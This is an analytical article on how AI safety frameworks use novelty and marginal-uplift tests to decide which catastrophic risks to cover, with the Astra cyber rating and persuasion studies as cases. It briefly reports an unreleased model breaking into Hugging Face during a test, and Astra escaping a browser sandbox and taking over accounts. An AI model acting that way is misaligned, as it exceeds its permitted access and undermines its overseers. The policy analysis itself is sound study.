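# Novelty and marginal-uplift tests in AI safety frameworks: excluding risks that exist without AI

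## Safety frameworks and the comparison with a world without AI

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the catastrophes that their most capable models might help cause. A framework names the severe risks the developer tests for and sets out what the developer does when a model reaches a given level. Many frameworks include a comparison with a world without the model, or without advanced AI altogether. A developer may use a novelty test, covering a risk only if nobody could bring it about without advanced AI, or a marginal-uplift test, acting only when a model adds enough to what people could already do. Both tests exclude some harms because those harms would happen anyway, and the dispute is over which harms a developer may exclude for that reason.

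Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest safety frameworks in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed a voluntary commitment to write their own, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen frameworks by October 2025. Their names vary, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Developers also revise them often, and the research organisation METR lists Anthropic's at version 3.1 in its index, *Published company policies*.

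Safety frameworks add scrutiny for the worst risks from AI, while developers' broader policies cover ordinary misuse and malfunction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model heightens the risk, rather than being a similarly effective alternative to tools such as search engines; the harm could be severe and widespread; there is a credible pathway to the harm; and the harm could be immediate or irreversible.

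Most frameworks therefore concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts, a minority add other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale. Frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, although both are prominent risks.

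### From a risk to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example of a typical safety framework, and in May 2026 the company confirmed that it remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The framework begins with criteria for which categories of capability OpenAI tracks. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (roughly, out of reach without advanced AI) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In April 2025 OpenAI listed biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research).

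For each category, OpenAI develops threat scenarios that describe how a model could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a person with basic technical training might use a model to make a known biological agent. The company uses these scenarios to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a scenario becomes a serious prospect. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" capability opens a route with no ready precedent.

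Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. It uses a version that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined adversary could extract. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group examines the safeguards, such as trained refusals, monitoring of users and restrictions on access. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

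Specialists call rules of this form if-then commitments, and uncertainty alone can trigger them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

### Baseline, uplift, marginal risk and total risk

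Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and regulators in older industries set limits on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The paper observes that AI developers increasingly look at the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it, rather than at the absolute level of risk.

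The *baseline* is the situation without the model, against which a developer measures the model's effect. It may be a world with no advanced AI, such as the tools of 2021, or one that already contains other companies' models. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than with the baseline resources. *Total risk* is the whole risk that exists once the model is available, whatever its causes. *Marginal risk* is the part that the model adds:

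marginal risk = P(harm with the model) − P(harm at the baseline)

Both probabilities refer to the same harm over the same period, and the first of them is the total risk. One can also put the comparison as a ratio, which tells how many times likelier the harm has become:

risk ratio = P(harm with the model) ÷ P(harm at the baseline)

A model that changes nothing has a marginal risk of zero and a ratio of 1, while one that helps defenders more than attackers has a negative marginal risk and a ratio below 1. Marginal risk can never exceed total risk, because probabilities cannot be negative. The two are equal when the baseline is zero, in which case the ratio is undefined. Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, is a similar case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that such scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense, whereas for misuse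 an analyst can start from historical frequencies and past incidents.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) instead defines marginal risks as novel cyber threats that AI introduces or amplifies, which makes them a list of threats rather than a quantity.

Uplift is also easily confused with marginal risk. Researchers can measure uplift directly, with a controlled trial that compares a group with access to the model with a group without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's description of this method. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the baseline is typically what people can find through internet searches. To assess marginal risk, researchers must also estimate how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and what else would stop them.

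*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows one way to calculate marginal risk from uplift. The developer first estimates the existing risk from how much time a novice would need to cause the harm without the AI assistant and how many novices would be willing to spend that time. The developer then makes the same estimate for a world with the assistant, first without safeguards and then with the extra time and effort that safeguards impose. The marginal risk is this final figure minus the existing risk. On this model, a large uplift may add very little risk if hardly anybody wants to cause the harm, while a small uplift may add a good deal if thousands of people are already trying.

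Two invented cases show how far the measures can diverge. Suppose that either event would kill a thousand people.

| Event | Baseline, per year | With the model (total risk) | Marginal risk | Ratio | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a hospital network | 20% | 20.5% | 0.5 percentage points | 1.025 | 5 |
| Release of a toxin by an amateur | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.099 percentage points | 100 | about 1 |

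The total risk of the cyberattack is alarmingly high, but the model accounts for only a small share of it. The model accounts for 99% of the toxin risk, but that risk totals only one in a thousand. A developer that acted only on increases of at least tenfold would therefore act on the toxin but not the cyberattack, while one that acted only on increases above 0.3 percentage points would do the opposite.

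*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours the difference, because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. That seems right, but comparing probabilities means little without also specifying how severe the harm is. If the toxin would kill 100,000 people, the extra expected deaths come to 99 a year, which makes the toxin much the worse of the two.

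### The case for the comparison

The simplest argument for the comparison is that a developer controls only its own model's effect on the risk. If the hospital network faces a 20% chance of a serious attack without the model, withholding the model leaves that chance at 20%. A limit on total risk of, say, 1%, applied to each model separately, would block a model that added nothing to the risk, and even one that cut it from 20% to 15%. Distinguishing these models from one that raises the risk requires comparing the risk with and without each model.

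A related argument is that AI should not be blamed for providing information that is already in a library. If a chatbot repeats a textbook account of how a pathogen spreads, the information is alarming, but a reader could have found it in the textbook. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to models that anyone can download, stating that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It also warns that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may follow, since users can later retrain the model and remove its protections.

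Laboratory trials and expert testing require money and the time of a small number of specialists, so a developer that treated every conceivable misuse as a potential catastrophe would do all of the tests badly. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Comparing AI with existing tools further narrows the list of risks to test.

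Too much caution also does harm, because the same capability is often both dangerous and useful. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biological research skills, which could advance drug discovery but could also lower the barriers to making a biological weapon. If a developer suppressed such skills wherever total risk was high, researchers would lose useful help, and safety would improve little where the danger came from other sources.

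Williams and colleagues criticize some uses of marginal risk but consider the approach sensible in general. They also say that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. This is truer of uplift than of marginal risk itself. A trial can show that people complete more steps of a task with a model, but it cannot supply the two probabilities in the formula. Since both probabilities are poorly known, so is the difference between them.

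Supporters can also cite a principle in European transport regulation known by its French initials GAMAB, "globally at least as good", under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But GAMAB allows no increase in risk over the existing standard, whereas a marginal-uplift test in a safety framework generally allows any increase that falls short of "significant" or "material". A new railway signalling system also normally replaces an old one, while a new AI model is added to the models and tools already in use.

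### Where the comparison enters

A developer can compare the world with its model to the world without it when deciding which risks to cover, where to set a threshold, how strong the safeguards must be, and whether to release the model. OpenAI makes some comparison in all four decisions. The arguments above support some of these comparisons better than others.

Developers decide which risks a framework covers before they measure them. Because attention is limited, it makes sense to compare risks with a world without AI at this stage, but mistakes are hard to detect because a category that fails the test gets no threshold and no routine measurement against one. A strict novelty test would exclude the hospital cyberattack because such attacks already happen, even though the table shows the model adding more expected deaths there than with the toxin. OpenAI partly guards against this by keeping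 a second list of "research categories", which are capabilities that do not meet its criteria but that it continues to study. Other rules can also cover a risk that the framework excludes. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, it kept its separate rules against political manipulation.

The comparison with a world without AI fits most naturally in thresholds, because they are meant to show when a model starts to make a difference, and a developer can repeat the test on each new model. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The baseline for self-improvement is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. For cybersecurity, the framework gives no date and refers to removing "existing bottlenecks". The weakness of these thresholds is vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers'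 Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 25% for quantified thresholds, partly because the developer had not defined how much uplift counts as "material".

For safeguards, the question is whether restricting the model would reduce risk, rather than what the model can do. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The baseline is then a competitor's model rather than a world without AI, and OpenAI may know little about that model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* identifies another difficulty with taking competitors into account: each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

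At release, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' deployments already pose, alongside the model's capabilities and safeguards. There is still reason to focus on marginal risk, since a company that withholds a model removes only the risk that model would have added. But people exposed to a harm bear all of it, whichever models contributed, so they also have reason to ask about total risk. The manner of release also matters, because a company that serves a model from its own computers can tighten the safeguards if its estimate of marginal risk proves too low. If it has published the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify the model, it cannot recall them.

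## The "net new" criterion

"Net new" is a condition that a risk must meet before a safety framework covers it. Meta introduced the condition on 3 February 2025, OpenAI adopted a version ten weeks later, and Meta revised its own in April 2026. All three versions require that the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools. Whether a risk meets the condition therefore depends almost entirely on how the developer describes the outcome.

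### Three wordings

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A risk was plausible if Meta could trace a causal route to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along that route. An outcome was instantaneous if people would feel its catastrophic effects at once, and irremediable if no feasible measure could then prevent them.

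OpenAI credited Meta's list in a footnote to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI added a fifth condition, that tests can measure the dangerous capability. It also replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and gave figures for the deaths and economic damage that count as severe. Meta kept its four conditions in the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026.

In each framework, a risk must meet every condition, so even a severe risk does not qualify if it is not novel. A harm that could kill a million people is excluded if somebody could already cause it, as described, without AI. Meta acknowledges in the 2026 version that some catastrophic harms will fail a condition and says it handles them through other safety processes.

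| Framework | Words introducing scale, actor and cost | Comparison world | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | "i.e." | Existing tools and resources | Plausible; catastrophic; instantaneous or irremediable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "including" | Existing tools and resources, for example those of 2021, without frontier AI | Plausible; measurable; severe; instantaneous or irremediable |
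| Meta, April 2026 | "e.g." | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI | Plausible; catastrophic; instantaneous or irremediable |

After the shared wording, each developer explains "as described" by listing the scale of the outcome, the threat actor and the cost. Meta's original "i.e." limited the list to these three features. With "including" or "e.g.", a developer can also count others, such as speed or secrecy. Even in 2025, Meta's practice was looser than its wording, since its cyber scenarios included attacks notable for taking little time.

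Both later wordings also specify a world without frontier or general-purpose AI, which closes a gap in Meta's 2025 wording. That wording did not exclude AI from "existing tools and resources". Read literally, a capable chatbot could count as an existing tool as soon as people could use it, and whatever it made possible would no longer be net new.

### One outcome, described coarsely and finely

Whether an outcome is net new depends on how it is described. The release of a known pathogen is not net new, because the anthrax letters of 2001 showed that it can happen without AI. But the release of the same pathogen by a novice, for a small sum, is net new if no novice could have done it with older tools, even if the number of deaths is the same.

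In a hypothetical example, only a trained specialist can make and release a certain pathogen without AI, at a cost of at least $200,000, but with AI anyone can do it for $5,000.

| Description of the outcome | Possible without AI? | Net new? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody releases the pathogen | Yes | No |
| A specialist releases it | Yes | No |
| A specialist releases it for under $50,000 | No | Yes |
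| A novice releases it | No | Yes |
| A novice releases it for $5,000 | No | Yes |

The logic is simple to write down. Treat each way of causing the harm as a combination of scale, actor and cost. Let *W* be the set of combinations that are possible without AI, *A* the set that are possible with it, and *D* the set that the developer's description covers. Then:

net new: *D* and *W* have no member in common

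plausible: *D* and *A* have at least one member in common

Adding detail to a description can only remove combinations from *D*, so it can turn a failure into a pass but never a pass on novelty into a failure. If AI makes even one severe combination newly possible, the developer can write a description that covers only that combination and passes both conditions.

This holds however small the change is. If AI cut the cost of the attack from $200,000 to $199,000, then "an attack for less than $200,000" would be net new. That is clearly not a new catastrophic risk, but the three wordings don't rule it out, because none sets a minimum difference in scale, actor or cost.

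### What the criterion excludes

On this reading, the criterion completely excludes a severe harm only if AI makes no new combination possible. Any further exclusion depends on how the developer chooses to describe the harm, and the published frameworks contain many fine-grained descriptions.

Meta's 2026 framework covers hacking, theft of company secrets and scams, all of which long predate AI. They meet the net new criterion because Meta specifies attacks that take "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible without frontier AI. The word "significantly" adds a test of size, which the criterion itself lacks. In biology and chemistry, Meta includes the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, so only the actors are new. OpenAI's High threshold for biology similarly concerns novices and known threats. Under its High threshold for cybersecurity,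 the new harm is a greater volume of existing kinds of attack.

Some risks meet the criterion automatically because they cannot exist without AI. Loss of control of an AI system is one. AI self-improvement is another, and it is the only category for which OpenAI explicitly cites the criterion. OpenAI gave the category its own threshold in 2025 because it presented a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", namely a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track.

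OpenAI left out three kinds of risk, and it does not attribute any of these decisions to a failure on novelty. It moved nuclear and radiological capability to its research list because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It put autonomous replication, in which a model survives and spreads by itself, on the same list because the threat models were immature. It dropped persuasion, saying that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and pointed to its definition of severe harm.

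The word "cannot" leaves one gap in the criterion. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year without AI and a 30% chance with it. People can already carry it out without AI, and the actor, cost and size of each attack may be unchanged. A strict reading therefore excludes the attack, even though AI makes it thirty times as likely. A developer can avoid this result by reading "scale" to include the number of attacks. OpenAI comes close to doing so when it describes its biological risk as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, but it could include that risk without this reading because novices were a new kind of actor.

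The criterion does more to shape how developers describe harms than to filter them out. It requires a developer to state who would cause the harm, at what scale and at what cost, and to show that AI changes at least one of these. This is useful, but it does not settle which harms belong in a framework. Two developers could apply the same criterion in good faith and produce quite different lists.

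### A new outcome, a new route and a new weapon

OpenAI uses a further novelty test to separate the two capability thresholds for each category already in its framework. The High threshold concerns existing routes to severe harm, while the Critical threshold concerns a route with "no ready precedent".

A framework limited to net-new risks can still have a threshold for existing ones, because "net new" applies to the outcome and "Critical" applies to the route. If a novice uses an AI model to make a known pathogen, the risk is net new because the novice could not have made it before, but it is High rather than Critical because specialists have already taken the same route.

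The consequences also differ. At Critical, OpenAI's table of thresholds requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

The specific conditions for Critical do not always match the general definition. In biology, one condition is that the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which is clearly unprecedented. Another is that the model, connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. This includes making known, regulated pathogens, so only the method has to be new. For self-improvement, one indicator is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This indicator measures speed, and the choice of a fifth is arbitrary.

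Anthropic separates its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by the weapon's novelty, with the lower threshold covering known weapons and the higher one covering novel weapons. This differs from OpenAI's and Meta's net new tests. A novice making a weapon from a known pathogen would be net new under both tests but would fall under Anthropic's lower threshold. Conversely, a large state laboratory might design a novel pathogen without AI. The weapon would be new, but that laboratory producing it at that cost would not be a net new outcome.

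In one of Meta's 2026 scenarios, which falls between these cases, a group with extensive resources uses AI to "meaningfully accelerate" its development of a novel biological agent. If the group could have succeeded without AI at the same cost but a few years later, the outcome is net new only because it comes sooner. The scenario therefore fits the 2026 wording, which uses "e.g.", better than the 2025 wording, which uses "i.e."

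Explicit novelty criteria do not seem to be standard across the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies nine features that recur in developers' policies, such as conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy, none of which is a net-new condition. METR also stresses that each policy is distinct, so the list does not show whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI applies a similar filter when choosing which risks to cover.

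### The Astra decision

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026, to Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It then ran more tests and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the first condition.

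The evidence came from benchmarks and from assessments led by experts:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training.
- The company therefore built a version with 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it found and used two zero-days along the way.
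- In the expert-led work, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The perfect benchmark score is the weakest part of this evidence because the benchmark tests the exploitation of known flaws, which is not what the threshold describes. The new zero-days and the browser attack are directly relevant. They cover only a few pieces of software, so the claim about "many" well-defended systems requires some extrapolation, which seems reasonable given how widely people use browsers and operating systems.

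In the post, OpenAI compared Astra with its own previous model. It did not argue that Astra had opened a route to harm with no ready precedent, and it reported no comparison with what human specialists can do without AI. Whether the route has a precedent again depends on how it is described. Specialists already find unknown browser flaws and chain them together, so "exploiting an unknown browser flaw" has many precedents, but a machine doing this across many systems with nobody guiding it arguably has none. OpenAI avoided this difficulty by relying on the specific conditions in its table.

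The Critical rating delayed Astra but did not prevent its release. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development, tested its safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release of GPT-6 Astra.

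Such a release would have been harder to reconcile with the company's earlier policy. Fortune (2025) reported that before version 2, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Version 2 allows release at any risk level if the company judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the new version better structured than the old one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally did not say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

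### Objections to the criterion

The sharpest criticism of OpenAI's list concerns the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the case for removing it unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of AI persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also pointed to OpenAI's original framework, which set a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief contrary to their interests.

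An "influence operation" is not net new, because propaganda is ancient, but a tool that met that threshold and could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would be new however it was described, because nobody has ever had one. If persuasion belongs outside the framework, it must fail another condition, such as whether the harm is severe enough or whether its effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz's complaint is better aimed at those conditions, and at OpenAI for not saying which of them persuasion fails.

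OpenAI replies that many of the problems require society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of AI-generated content. OpenAI thereby explains where the safeguards should go, but not why it should stop measuring persuasion under the framework. Keeping persuasion on the research list would have been a small burden on the company.

A more general objection is that the developer writes the descriptions of harms, and so largely decides which harms are new. A company that wanted a short list could describe harms in broad terms and declare them old. Publication limits this freedom. Meta publishes its catastrophic outcomes and OpenAI publishes its thresholds, so outsiders can see the descriptions and propose better ones. But publication protects less against the omission of risks, which is the concern here, because a harm that the company considered and rejected may leave no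 trace for outsiders to criticise.

It is also unclear why developers need the criterion if it excludes so little. Their thresholds already compare the model with a world without it, so a risk to which AI adds nothing would never reach a threshold. A rough check at the start makes sense because specialist testing is scarce, but that scarcity is a poor reason to make the check an absolute condition, especially one that could exclude a harm whose likelihood has risen thirtyfold.

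OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does not include the net-new criterion. It sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, and it defines the relevant risks as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. These include the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference.

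The omission alone does not explain why manipulation is back on the list, because the legal framework also sets a much lower bar for severity and follows the categories of outside laws. But a developer can leave novelty out of its inclusion criteria and still use comparisons later. For example, the legal framework's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, including its comparison with the tools of 2021.

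### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It designated Astra as Critical in September before making that update, using the same two cybersecurity conditions it had published in April 2025.

By then OpenAI was revising the framework. On 18 August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building. The causes were Astra's results and an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI's announcement the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was milder. It said that the company would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach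 that "builds on and extends beyond" it.

OpenAI described changes to how it trains and tests models, including stronger isolation of the computers that run model-written code, closer monitoring during training, and a demand for better evidence that a model behaves as intended. The monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the activity it covers. OpenAI did not mention the inclusion criteria.

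In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes the company's protections from research through to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the net-new criterion stands as the company wrote it in April 2025.

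The criterion may matter less in a new version of OpenAI's framework, even if its wording stays the same. Human hackers broke into companies long before the Hugging Face incident, but in that incident the actor was an AI model. Harms with an AI model as the threat actor cannot occur in a world without AI, so they are all net new by definition. If the next framework concentrates on what models do by themselves during training and testing, OpenAI will have to rely almost entirely on the plausibility, measurement and severity conditions to select risks.

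## Harms that AI makes cheaper, faster or more frequent

AI can create novel harms, which nobody could cause before, such as loss of control of an AI system. It can also accelerate old harms by making them cheaper, quicker, easier, larger or more frequent, which is mostly what it does to fraud, propaganda and hacking. Novelty tests can wrongly exclude accelerated harms, even though these can do more damage than novel ones. For example, if a type of fraud costs its victims $10 billion a year, a tenfold increase adds $90 billion in annual losses.

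### How a harm accelerates

A rough formula separates the ways in which AI can add to an existing harm:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | Each actor can afford more attempts, and smaller targets become worth the trouble |
| Less time | Each actor fits more attempts into a year, and defenders have less time to react |
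| Less skill | More people are able to try |
| More victims | Each success does more harm |
| Higher frequency | Attempts become more common, because of the changes above or because more people want to try |

Modest changes can combine into a large one because the terms multiply. If AI doubles the number of scammers, the number of people each one contacts and the share of those people who pay, losses rise eightfold. A developer that tested each change separately, and acted only on increases of threefold or more, would not act on any of the three.

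The formula can also exaggerate. Scammers compete for the same victims, and people who receive three times as many fraudulent messages may come to distrust all of them. Besides, more of one ingredient helps only so far when another is scarce. Suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of the work behind a harm by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest alone. As a fraction of the original time, the project now takes:

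(1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the time saved by speeding up part of a project is limited by that part's share of the total time. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the project takes 19% of the original time. If it speeds up only 20% of the work tenfold, the project takes 82%. The same arithmetic applies to cost. How much AI accelerates an existing harm therefore depends heavily on whether it relieves the bottleneck, which is different for fraud, persuasion, hacking and nuclear weapons.

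### When more of the same becomes different

A gradual fall in cost can have an abrupt effect. Suppose winning a victim's trust takes $500 of labour. Scammers will then leave alone anyone they expect to take less than $500 from. If AI cuts the cost to $20, defrauding many poorer people becomes profitable. Those people face a new danger even though the method is old.

Volume can also overwhelm the institutions that keep a harm in check. A bank whose staff can review 1,000 suspicious transfers a day will cope if the number rises from 500 to 1,000. If it doubles again, 1,000 transfers a day go through without review. The second doubling does far more harm than the first, but a developer that looked only at how much the model helped scammers would measure the same doubling both times.

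No fixed multiple can therefore mark the point at which more of an old harm becomes a new one. For these harms, it seems better to ask how much harm the model adds than whether the harm is new. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes roughly this approach. Its misuse thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI, so an old harm can reach a threshold if AI adds enough of it. But Google then has to estimate how much AI adds, which is usually harder than showing that something has never happened before.

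### Scams

Meta's AI safety framework has covered automated long-form fraud since 2025. In a long-form scam, the fraudster builds the victim's trust over weeks or months. One kind is "pig butchering", in which someone posing as a friend or lover steers the victim into a sham investment. These scams take a lot of labour because somebody has to keep every conversation going.

In Meta's 2026 scenario, AI takes over that labour by choosing the victims, inventing personalities, writing the messages, grooming the targets and moving the money. Meta's list of the capabilities that would make this possible includes running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts, and laundering the proceeds with minimal human help. Removing the manual work would let scam centres reach far more people.

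Meta's test for fraud is less specific than its test for hacking. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta must test it on harder and more realistic ones. Meta gives no such figure for fraud. Its analysts study current scams to find the largest bottlenecks, then build a test for each AI capability that might remove one. This is a sensible way to check whether AI could speed up fraud, but outsiders cannot tell from it how capable a model would have to be for Meta to rate it high risk.

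Fraud also does not clearly meet another of Meta's conditions, that a harm be either instantaneous or irremediable. Total losses from fraud build up gradually, and Meta says that harms which "unfold gradually" may fall outside the framework. Fraud qualifies only if the condition applies to each victim's loss rather than to the total, but many other gradual harms would then qualify too.

The best experimental evidence concerns one part of the crime, persuading people to hand over money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI systems were more than three times as effective as the canvassers at persuading people, in text conversations, to donate real money to Save the Children.

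*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested whether a model could influence investment decisions. Participants in Britain, the United States and India divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to push them towards one of the funds, while others read one-sided information cards. Those who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to change which fund they favoured, and more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy.

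AI is also very cheap labour. The lowest-paid human persuaders in the Hackenburg experiments earned £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical conversation of about 14 minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of a chatbot conversation at around $0.05. Scam centres may pay their workers far less, or nothing, so they would save less by using AI.

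These experiments make Meta's scenario believable, but they do not show how much fraud AI has caused. The charity appeal was honest and the investment task took one sitting, whereas a long-form scammer must keep up a lie for weeks and then get the money past a bank. A rise in recorded fraud would not show how much AI contributed either, because fraud can grow for other reasons. Measuring AI's share requires an estimate of how much scammers would have stolen without it.

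### Persuasion

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it cited its definition of severe harm and the need for solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It did not say that persuasion failed the novelty test.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists several measures that would take the framework's place: the company's Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, such as covert influence operations. OpenAI also says it continues to study how persuasive its models are.

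The severity argument depends on OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election might not cause any of these on the required scale. Persuasion may therefore be excluded because the definition leaves out political harm, rather than because the harm is small.

#### How persuasive AI has become

The evidence on how persuasive AI is has changed quickly. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots built on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both immediately raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

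Newer models did better in two further experiments, which Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran with 19,145 people and seven models for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. On immigration, the four models in the first experiment moved support by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a human advocate's video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, against 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault blanked out the advertisement, so the researchers adapted its figure from their earlier study.

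Hackenburg and colleagues chose much stronger human opponents. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI.

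The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took roughly 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To find the source of the AI's advantage, the researchers held it to human speed and length, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. This is a clear case of acceleration. The AI had no technique that the debaters lacked, but it outperformed every human in the experiments by supplying more information more quickly.

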